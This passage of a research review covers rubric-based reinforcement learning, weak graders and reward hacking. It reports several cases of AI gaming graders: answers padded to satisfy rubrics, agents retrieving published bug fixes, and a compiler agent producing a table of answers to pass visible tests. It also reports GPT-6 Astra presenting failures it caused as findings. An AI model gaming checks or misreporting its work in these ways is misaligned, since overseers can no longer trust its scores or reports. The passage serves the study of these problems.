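Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, a writing test judged by GPT-5.2, the trained model's win rate over the original reached about 75% by step 1300, while the win rate from training with a static rubric levelled off at 55% to 65%. The method also raised HealthBench scores by 14.6% on the full test and by 25.4% on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had validated.

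Leaving out parts of the method showed that the two domains benefited from different things:

| Training method | FictionBench win rate | HealthBench, full | HealthBench, validated subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static rubric, single scores | 57.5% | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Static rubric, pairs | 69.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Growing rubric, single scores | 55.7% | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Growing rubric, pairs | 73.9% | +14.6% | +25.4% |

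Comparing pairs produced most of the improvement for stories, while the growing rubric produced most of it for health advice. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to score one reply at a time. A judge can check whether a reply lists a treatment's side effects without seeing another reply, but can more easily judge whether a story has a clear plot by comparing it with another story. Random orders of the criteria did as well as the planned one.

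The evidence has several weaknesses. Models did all the scoring except the annotators' comparisons, and the models' judgments were not always consistent. On another writing test, Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories 59% of the time, but when it scored stories individually against a rubric, their average fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0. The health result may overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers drew on HealthBench's grading rubrics when they wrote the training criteria. The largest model they trained had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

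The trained 4-billion-parameter model also remained well behind larger ones. Its win rate against the untrained 14-billion-parameter model rose from 1.8% to 27.9%, so a better training method made up for only part of the size difference. The main run ended 100 steps after the last criterion was added, so it is unclear whether the model could have kept improving without someone writing more criteria.

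### Training a model to plan research

Research planning is closer to the work that matters for AI progress, and checking a plan properly means running the experiments. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) avoided this by extracting rubrics from published papers. For each paper, one model wrote down the research goal and 15 criteria that a good plan should meet, and a second model kept the best ten. The model in training, Qwen3-30B, was given only the goal and had to write a plan of at most 750 words. A frozen copy of it then graded the plan against the criteria. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also satisfied seven general guidelines, on matters such as detail, justification and cost. The reward was the share of criteria met, with a penalty for plans that ran too long.

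The grader was no more capable than the model it was grading, but it had notes based on research that people had already finished. In trials with a smaller planner, plans met 29.7% of the criteria when the grader's notes included criteria specific to each goal and 20.9% when they didn't, as judged by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The untrained planner met 12.0%.

Twenty-five machine learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans 70.0% of the time and gave them an average of 7.89 out of 10, up from 7.31. They usually judged them sounder (72.5%) and more likely to lead to good results (73.4%), but judged them more feasible only 36.4% of the time and clearer to carry out only 43.7% of the time.

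The grader had a matching blind spot. It rated the plans as more efficient in cost and effort as training went on, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less efficient. The two graders' overall scores also diverged after about step 120, as the plans filled with superfluous detail. The researchers relied on the stronger model to decide when to stop, and used the version from step 100. They point out that a developer training a frontier model has no stronger model to consult and would need human experts instead.

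Nobody carried out the plans, so the study measured how experts judged their quality in 45 minutes. Those judgments are a much better measure than the training score, but some flaws in a research plan appear only when the experiment fails. Goel and colleagues also suggest that training may have drawn out planning ability that the model already had. In Rad and colleagues' theory, too, this kind of training makes good attempts more common but can't produce a kind of solution that the model never tries. Rubrics from finished papers may therefore teach a model to plan as thoroughly as a careful researcher without teaching it to find directions that no researcher has thought of.

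### Rubrics in frontier models

Developers of much larger models now use similar methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its models on hard-to-verify tasks. DeepSeek dropped the usual reward model, a separate network that learns from large numbers of human ratings and gives each answer a single score. Instead, the model in training judges its own answers on tasks that come with rubrics, and DeepSeek trains its judging along with its writing. The company reports that this gives robust scores and better performance with only a small set of human annotations. Training the judging lets it keep up as the writing improves, which a frozen judge cannot do, but the model could also come to make the same mistakes in both.

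*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds signs of rubric-like criteria in three other major Chinese model families, Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, although their developers only partly document the practice. Such wide adoption suggests that rubrics are useful at scale, but it doesn't show how much they improve the models. DeepSeek merged more than ten specialist models into the final one, so the final model's test results don't isolate the effect of rubrics. Some of its skill at open-ended work may also have carried over from training on mathematics and code.

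Few controlled experiments use frontier-size models. In the studies Gupta and Joshi surveyed, the trained models rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Rubric Curriculum RL provides the best evidence on scale. The trained model's win rate over its own starting point rose with size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. If that trend continues, self-judging will work better for frontier models than for the small ones in these experiments.

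### How much weak grading costs

These results count against the claim that models improve only as far as something can grade them, if that means training needs reliable grades. In both of the studies that had people judge the results, the grader was a copy of the untrained model, and people preferred the trained model's work about 70% of the time. The results are compatible with the weaker claim that training needs some source of grades, because the grading criteria in both studies came from people or their published papers.

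It is hard to say how much faster a reliable grader would have been, since nobody has one for stories or research plans. Programming allows a rough comparison because tests can serve as the answer key. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested the effect of artificial grading errors. When the share of bad programs accepted and the share of good ones rejected both rose from 5% to 30%, a model's best score fell only from 0.892 to 0.869. Errors from real graders can do more damage. Gupta and Joshi report that when Plesner and colleagues used a small language model to grade programs, the best score was 0.704, compared with 0.871 when the grader had 30 billion parameters.

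Weak grading seems to slow some improvements on open-ended work a little and block others completely. The research planner's plans became more thorough, which its grader could detect, but the grader missed that they also became less practical. Static rubrics stopped helping the story writer after a few hundred steps. A larger judge may only postpone this problem. Liu and colleagues found that when judges scored answers without reasoning first, using larger ones led to a higher peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Changing the criteria prolonged the gains, at least until the list of criteria ran out.

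These gains required much less accuracy than an overseer would want. Goel and colleagues measured how well three frontier models, voting together, agreed with the experts about which research plan was better. The models scored 0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Like the judge who is right 60% of the time, such a jury can compare two models over many plans but is a poor basis for approving a single plan.

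## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over

Developers who lack a good grader for some kind of work can use rubrics or imperfect judges, or they can train a model on mathematics, code and other tasks that are easy to check and hope that what it learns carries over. If it carries over well, models could improve in a domain where nothing grades their work, and a shortage of verifiers there would slow human oversight much more than capabilities.

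### The optimistic view and a reply

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discussed the idea in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Bowkis and colleagues cite the interview for the suggestion that models will generalise to other domains, including ones where human judgment is systematically flawed, if developers keep extending reinforcement learning to more tasks that are mostly verifiable. One reason to expect this is that some habits are useful almost everywhere. A model that learns to question its assumptions and retrace its steps while solving equations might do the same while planning an experiment.

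Models write well even though no test suite can score an essay, which seems to support the view that skill carries over from checkable tasks. Bowkis and colleagues, who class writing as easy to supervise, think direct training on writing and similar tasks is a better explanation. That training uses human feedback or the models' critiques of their own work. Their reply removes this evidence for transfer without providing evidence against it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to train a model only on checkable tasks and then measure how well it does open-ended work.

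Even that test is limited because, as Bowkis and colleagues also point out, nobody can directly measure transfer to a task whose results nobody can evaluate. Researchers have therefore mostly measured transfer to conversation and writing, which people can judge fairly well.

### From mathematics to conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment, reported in *Where and What to Reward?*. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had learned to predict text but had not been trained as an assistant. Each training run used 5,000 prompts and the same algorithm, but the type of prompt and the grader varied. The prompts were competition mathematics, general questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests. The grader was either a check of the model's final answer against the correct one or a reward model that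 had learned from human preferences and never saw a correct answer.

They then tested each trained model on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and two sets of open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard). On the open-ended tests, the score is how often another AI model picks the trained model's reply over a reference reply.

| Training prompts | Grader | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
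|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| General questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| General questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 4.3 to 29.9, even though the model practised no chat requests and the grader checked only final answers. Training directly on chat raised the score to 61.2. Mathematics training thus produced 45% of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, it produced 71%. With a model twice the size, the shares were 43% on AlpacaEval and 59% on Arena-Hard.

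Some of this transfer may be shallow. A model with no training as an assistant often gives disorderly replies, and almost any training that rewards complete answers might fix that. The scores also depend on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced it with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9 for the mathematics-trained model and 21.9 for the chat-trained one, though the chat-trained model still scored higher.

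Skill also carried over from chat to mathematics. The chat-trained model did almost as well on MATH500 as the model trained on mathematics with an answer key. It fell clearly behind only on AIME, a harder contest, where it scored 11.7 against 14.3. A reliable check therefore added little even in mathematics, where one is available. This is further evidence that training can work with an unreliable grader, although, as with the Qwen model that improved on random grades, the chat-trained model probably had some of the skill before this training.

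### Whether more checkable training closes the gap

If transfer is merely inefficient, developers could make up for it with more data. In an online discussion, Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, guessed that matching direct training on a task would most likely take 3 to 10 times as many examples from a nearby checkable task. His example was training on olympiad problems to improve at a looser task, such as comparing the clarity of two proofs. He also expected diminishing returns, so the multiplier would not stay constant.

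The results from Yin and colleagues allow a rough check of this guess for conversation. They compared their models with General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects. If ten checkable questions helped as much as one chat request, that training would help as much as 23,000 chat requests. But General-Reasoner scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, while Yin and colleagues' models scored 34.8 with 1,000 chat requests and 46.4 with 3,000.

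The comparison isn't exact, because General-Reasoner used a different training method, and conversation is further from science questions than judging proofs is from solving olympiad problems. Still, training on checkable questions seems to improve conversation only up to a limit, rather than slowly but steadily. An answer check gives the same reward to a helpful explanation and a baffling one if both end with the right number, so more questions of the same kind don't teach the model to explain itself. The general questions helped conversation more when a reward model graded the whole reply, raising the AlpacaEval score to 47.8.

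Other maths-trained models show a similar shortfall. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compared them with models trained to think before answering chat requests. The maths-trained models scored 10 to 25 points lower on average on tests of chat and creative writing. Adding the chat training to the best of them raised its scores somewhat but did not close the gap.

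How a model learns mathematics also affects what carries over. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 45.7 to 53.2 on four tests that need little reasoning, such as conversational question answering and instruction following. Training it instead to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions lowered the average to 29.0 or 21.1, depending on the style of solution.

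Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model much less than imitation did. Reinforcement learning most shifted the likelihood of logical connectives such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation also shifted many words unrelated to the problem. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning can strengthen general habits of reasoning. But the evidence for transfer to open-ended work is thin, because all four tests have answers that a program can mark, and more than half of the improvement came from one of them. The score on instruction following rose only from 69.2 to 70.0.

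### Partial progress before the first success

Transfer could also be going unnoticed if people only check whether a model's work is good enough to use. In the blog experiment, twelve models tried to reproduce a published study. A correct program needed a judge that could recognise a digit from six pixels, and a game in which an honest player and a liar take turns choosing those pixels. The number of requirements met rose for years, even though almost every attempt failed.

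GPT-3 soon drifted off the task. GPT-3.5 could define the digit classifier but made mistakes, such as not training it on only a few pixels. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the hardest parts. The first model to write a real search through the game's possible moves was o1, in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly right but had subtle errors. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards substantially reproduced the study, and all three of GPT-5.6's did.

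In 2023, the task would have looked like a bad candidate for reinforcement learning, because the attempts were too weak for any check to rank. Once some attempts included a working judge and others did not, the list of requirements could distinguish between them. A task that seems impossible to grade today may therefore become gradable as models improve at it, without a new kind of check.

Better attempts can also be harder to grade. One later error was a missing minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the liar help the honest player. Finding that error takes a careful reader who knows how the game should work, while anyone can see that a placeholder is empty.

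The experiment provides little evidence about transfer. The task consists largely of writing code, which developers train models on directly, so that training alone could explain the improvement. The models may also have read about the original study, which dates from 2018. Research ideas might be improving in the same hidden way, but this experiment can't show it.

### Research with a score to aim at

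In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models decide what experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a skill closer to open-ended research. They wrote eight new AI research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. This kept the model's programming ability from affecting the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an AI chip.

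The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for it. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as this standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need roughly 17 hours to get as far as the best expert did in 40. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts', had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

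Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training models specifically for this skill, so the trend could be a by-product of general progress. That would be an important example of transfer in frontier models, but the problems used to test the skill were also easy to check. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with an accurate score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute, and the models could see a version of that score after each experiment.

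To find out how much the models relied on that score, the researchers hid it on four of the problems. The models were told that their final work would be scored, but not how. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also favors the experts, who could see the score. If the drops are real, losing the verifier roughly halved the models' efficiency but did not stop them from making progress.

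In almost every run, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets similar to what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. The newer model seems to have made better substitute verifiers, but both models lost a similar share of their efficiency.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the research literature. It also found nothing new among about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either. About 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a standard one, and 8% modified one. The problems evidently rewarded skilful use of existing ideas, so they are a poor test of whether models can come up with new ones.

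### Work that people grade by hand

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own employees' work. Its October 2026 round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used a rubric of what they would require from an employee, and a task counted as automated only if the model met every item. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. They warn that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automation, because the items they met may have been the easier ones.

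The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work requiring judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' outputs so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

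In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Fable scored 17 points higher when people graded its work. In October, GPT-6 Astra had ranked above Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two tied on the work. If skill on benchmarks carried over evenly, models with similar benchmark results should do about equally well at the work. The 17-point difference suggests that they don't, although a handful of tasks can produce a large difference by chance, and the two companies may have trained their models differently on this kind of work.

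AI work that people grade by hand is clearly improving as well, though a strict standard can hide progress here too. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. On the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare AI agents' work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects on which the best agent did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newer agents also had better supporting software, so better models explain only part of the rise.

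### Whether the two measurements conflict

TasteVal found a model that experiments more efficiently than experts, while Epoch's test found one that could not meet an employer's standard on any task. Both results can hold because the tests measure different things. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models a fixed problem and measured how quickly they raised a score. Being wrong about why an experiment worked did little to hurt a model's score if its next result was better. Epoch's graders judged the whole piece of work, including whether its conclusions followed from its results, and failed a task for a single serious flaw.

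The two tests agree fairly well where they overlap. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake in the Epoch pilot when it took a fault in its own set-up for a discovery. In November, Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Models seem to be worse at judging what a result means than at producing one, and a score that updates after every experiment partly makes up for this.

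Neither test shows how much of the models' ability came from checkable tasks, because developers also train the models on human feedback and other kinds of work. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested part of that skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. They used 92 pairs for which experienced researchers had reported strong confidence in their judgments. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. The model's skill at checkable work had evidently not made it a good judge of proposals, as measured by agreement with the researchers. But if the researchers shared a mistaken belief about which research matters, a model that recognised the mistake would have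 scored lower.

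## Reward hacking under weak and strong graders

Reward hacking happens when a model raises the score its grader gives it without doing better work, and sometimes by doing worse work. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed that when the grader is a reward model, the training score and the quality of the work rise together at first. Then quality peaks and falls while the score keeps rising.

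Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when training with rubrics in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both graders' scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, GPT-4o-mini's score had reached 72%, while Claude's had fallen to about 28%. On science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. If Claude had only been stricter, its scores would have been lower throughout but would have kept rising with GPT-4o-mini's.

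Training against GPT-4o-mini as the grader improved the model for a while, but further training did harm. To find out how good a grader has to be, researchers need to change only the grader.

### One rubric, two graders

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran this comparison at the data company Scale AI. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the grader marked each criterion as met or not met. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and another with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, keeping all other training settings the same.

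A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Before training began, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

The graders differed less in accuracy when Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with human experts. On a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal weight, the weak grader scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong grader scored about 80 in both. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, hardly better than the strong grader. The panel is therefore useful as a second check, but it is probably wrong in some of the cases where it disagrees with the strong grader.

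### The exploitation rate

A rising score can mix real improvement with exploitation of the grader's mistakes. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. They compared the model's answers every 25 training steps and calculated

exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N),

where w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel models reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise.

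Suppose the grader newly credits three criteria in an answer about migraines. The panel also credits the first, naming a suitable treatment (weight 5). All three panel models reject the second, explaining when to go to hospital (weight 3). Two of the three reject the last (weight 2). Only the unanimous rejection counts as exploitation, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. The measure tends to underestimate the problem because it leaves out criteria that most, but not all, of the panel rejected.

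| Subject | Weak grader, start to end of training | Strong grader, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, all three panel models rejected about two thirds of what the grader counted as new progress. This rejection rate showed no upward trend with the strong grader. When larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were trained with the weak grader, the rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although these models gave better answers by the panel's standard.

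HealthBench, the test of health conversations, gives a separate view of the medical runs. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers:

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak grader | HealthBench score, strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Over the first 200 steps, the model trained with the weak grader gained 88% as much as the model trained with the strong grader. It then lost about a fifth of that gain, while the other model improved a little more. By step 450, the weak-grader model's total gain was only 62% as large as the strong-grader model's.

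### Three kinds of grading mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected, and had AI models sort them by cause. The mistakes were of three kinds, all roughly equally common.

In 36.0% of cases, the grader credited an answer that met only part of a criterion. If a criterion asks for a drug's dose and its side effects, for example, the grader might credit an answer that gives only the dose. In another 34.6%, it credited something the answer never stated. An answer that mentions liver damage might get credit for telling the patient to avoid alcohol. In the remaining 29.4%, the grader accepted something related but different, such as a general remark about blood pressure where the criterion asked for a specific threshold.

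The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Those proportions also barely changed during training, so the model apparently did not need to discover new ways to exploit the grader. In all three, the grader rewards answers that touch on many subjects without dealing with them properly. These errors are systematic, and a better grader makes fewer of them but still makes some.

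### When the rubric leaves things out

Even a perfect grader can only apply the rubric it has. To test the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from before and after the medical run with the strong grader. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The same judges also scored several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

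| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this, because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The model met 60.4% of the criteria asking for a safety disclaimer, up from 25.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead.

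When the model's answers to a prompt met more of the inclusion criteria, they tended to contain more false claims because they made more claims overall. The proportion of claims that were false did not tend to rise, so the model's medical knowledge had not necessarily declined.

The comparison without the rubric may exaggerate the decline. The judges were told to count false claims and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions are sensible for medical answers, but they favor the untrained model, whose answers are shorter. No people compared the answers. The result was milder on HealthBench, where doctors wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the weight is for avoiding something. There, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 57% of the comparisons that had a winner.

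A stronger grader still helped. When GPT-5.4 judged overall quality without the rubric, the medical model's score fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the score fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But an overseer who relied on three frontier models and the same rubric would have confidently approved the trained medical model, because better graders cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the rubric.

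### How much damage a bias does

Real graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduced one bias at a time. An ordinary AI judge scored each answer, and a second judge added a bonus if the answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise.

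Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1. Bonuses for certain words and for phrases of blessing cancelled most of the improvement, leaving scores of 44.4 and 43.2. The model learned to exploit all three bonuses, but only the one for self-praise made it worse than before training.

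The researchers tried four biases on each of two datasets, and in two of the eight cases the model never learned to exploit the bias. It tended to find a bias sooner when the favored feature was already common in good answers. In those cases, normal training made the feature more frequent before the model had learned to use it as a shortcut. This is a problem for developers because the features that a judge is most likely to mistake for quality are often common in good answers.

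### Slowing the decline

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent reward hacking with rubric dropout, which ignores a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step but always keeps at least three. It scores all attempts at a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted list to satisfy a "well organised" criterion no longer gets a reward for it every time.

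Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%. Using 50% dropout raised the average score over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. It did not improve the smallest model's score in medicine; that model has 1.7 billion parameters.

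Some rubrics contain duplicate criteria. If each of two duplicates is independently dropped 50% of the time, both are dropped only 25% of the time, so at least one usually remains to reward the same trick. Dropping similar criteria together raises the chance of removing both to 50%, and Yang and colleagues report that this improved Claude's scores further.

Stopping training at the peak would have achieved more than either method. The science model without dropout peaked at 67.5%, about ten points above the average late in training with dropout. But the developer needs a better grader to detect the peak, because the training grader's score keeps rising after it.

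Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that does not require a second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In the runs with the weak grader, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel's peak. A developer can use this to decide when to stop training, but not to judge whether the rubric had the right criteria.

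In the same test, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 out of 1 on medicine when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Training never brought the score without the rubric near 0.75. Since the model could already write most of what the rubric required, this suggests that training was teaching it less about medicine than about guessing what a grader would look for.

Another approach is to give some of the AI judge's decisions to an ordinary program. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, tried this on questions about images, where part of an answer is often checkable. An AI model picks out the relevant value from the answer, such as a time on a clock, and the program compares it with the correct value, which the AI model never sees. On normal answers, accuracy was 95.0% with the program and 95.3% without it. On answers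 written to fool the grader, the false positive rate was 18.0% with the program and 21.2% without it. Letting the AI model see the correct values raised the rate from 18.0% to 22.4%.

A developer who tested these graders only on normal answers would have thought them equally good. Even the best version accepted nearly a fifth of the answers designed to deceive it. Accuracy on normal answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a grader will work when training pushes a model towards answers the grader wrongly accepts.

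### Code with tests

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, explains why the team no longer relies on tests alone to grade software, even though a program either passes its tests or fails them. The team wants a verifier that can run at the scale training requires, reflects what the user wants, and withstands a model that is trying to get a high score. It argues that most verifiers have only two of these properties. Tests can run at that scale and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover little of what the user wants. Human experts judge well but cannot grade millions of attempts.

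The team tried four designs for different kinds of programming:

| Task | Verifier | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in existing software | Tests, with a monitor that watches how the model works | Far fewer solutions that rely on shortcuts |
| Building web pages | An AI judge that sees the page in use | Score on a human-graded test rose from 78 to 84 |
| Everyday programming help | Users' reactions to the model's work | Gain of 13.3 points on one private benchmark |
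| Building large programs | An AI agent that inspects the code | Better training data than a random selection |

For web pages, judges given only the code and screenshots led the model to write longer and longer code, but a judge given recordings of a program clicking through the page did not. For everyday help, the team analysed conversations between its company's software engineers and a coding assistant. After the opening requests, 20.0% of the engineers' replies expressed disapproval and only 3.5% approval. The rest were neutral, often because the engineer had moved on to the next request.

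The bug-fixing experiment provides the clearest measurements. Its tasks were bugs that the developers of real software projects had already fixed, and some models found the published fix instead of working out their own. In one sample, the model retrieved a fix in 4.3% of its attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts, so training rewarded retrieving fixes.

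The team then added a monitor that reads the record of the model's commands, internet access and edits, and penalises suspicious behaviour. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looks for new shortcuts and adds them to the monitor's list. Averaged over three benchmarks, the results were:

| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
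| Passed the tests with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, even though it solved far fewer bugs legitimately. The monitor's measured benefit is probably somewhat overstated, because the same list of shortcuts was used both to train the model and to evaluate it. A shortcut that the monitor cannot recognise would count as a legitimate fix. Some flagged attempts might also have succeeded without the shortcut.

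Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from open-source projects are sometimes too strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change, so other correct solutions may fail. The Qwen team found that tasks its model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or mismatched tests, so some failures that looked like limits of ability came from faults in the grading.

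### Programs that pass every visible test

Tests become less informative as programs grow. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging in size from a data-format reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features and use them to improve their programs. Hidden tests then checked whether the same features worked together, as the instructions required. The difference between the two pass rates shows how much the visible tests overstated a program's quality.

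Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. On one database task, a program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. Its commands for joining, grouping and filtering data each worked alone, but they did not share the information needed for a query that used all three. Longer programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size was only a rough predictor (R² = 0.21).

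One agent, asked to write a compiler, cheated by producing a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the search discarded the compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

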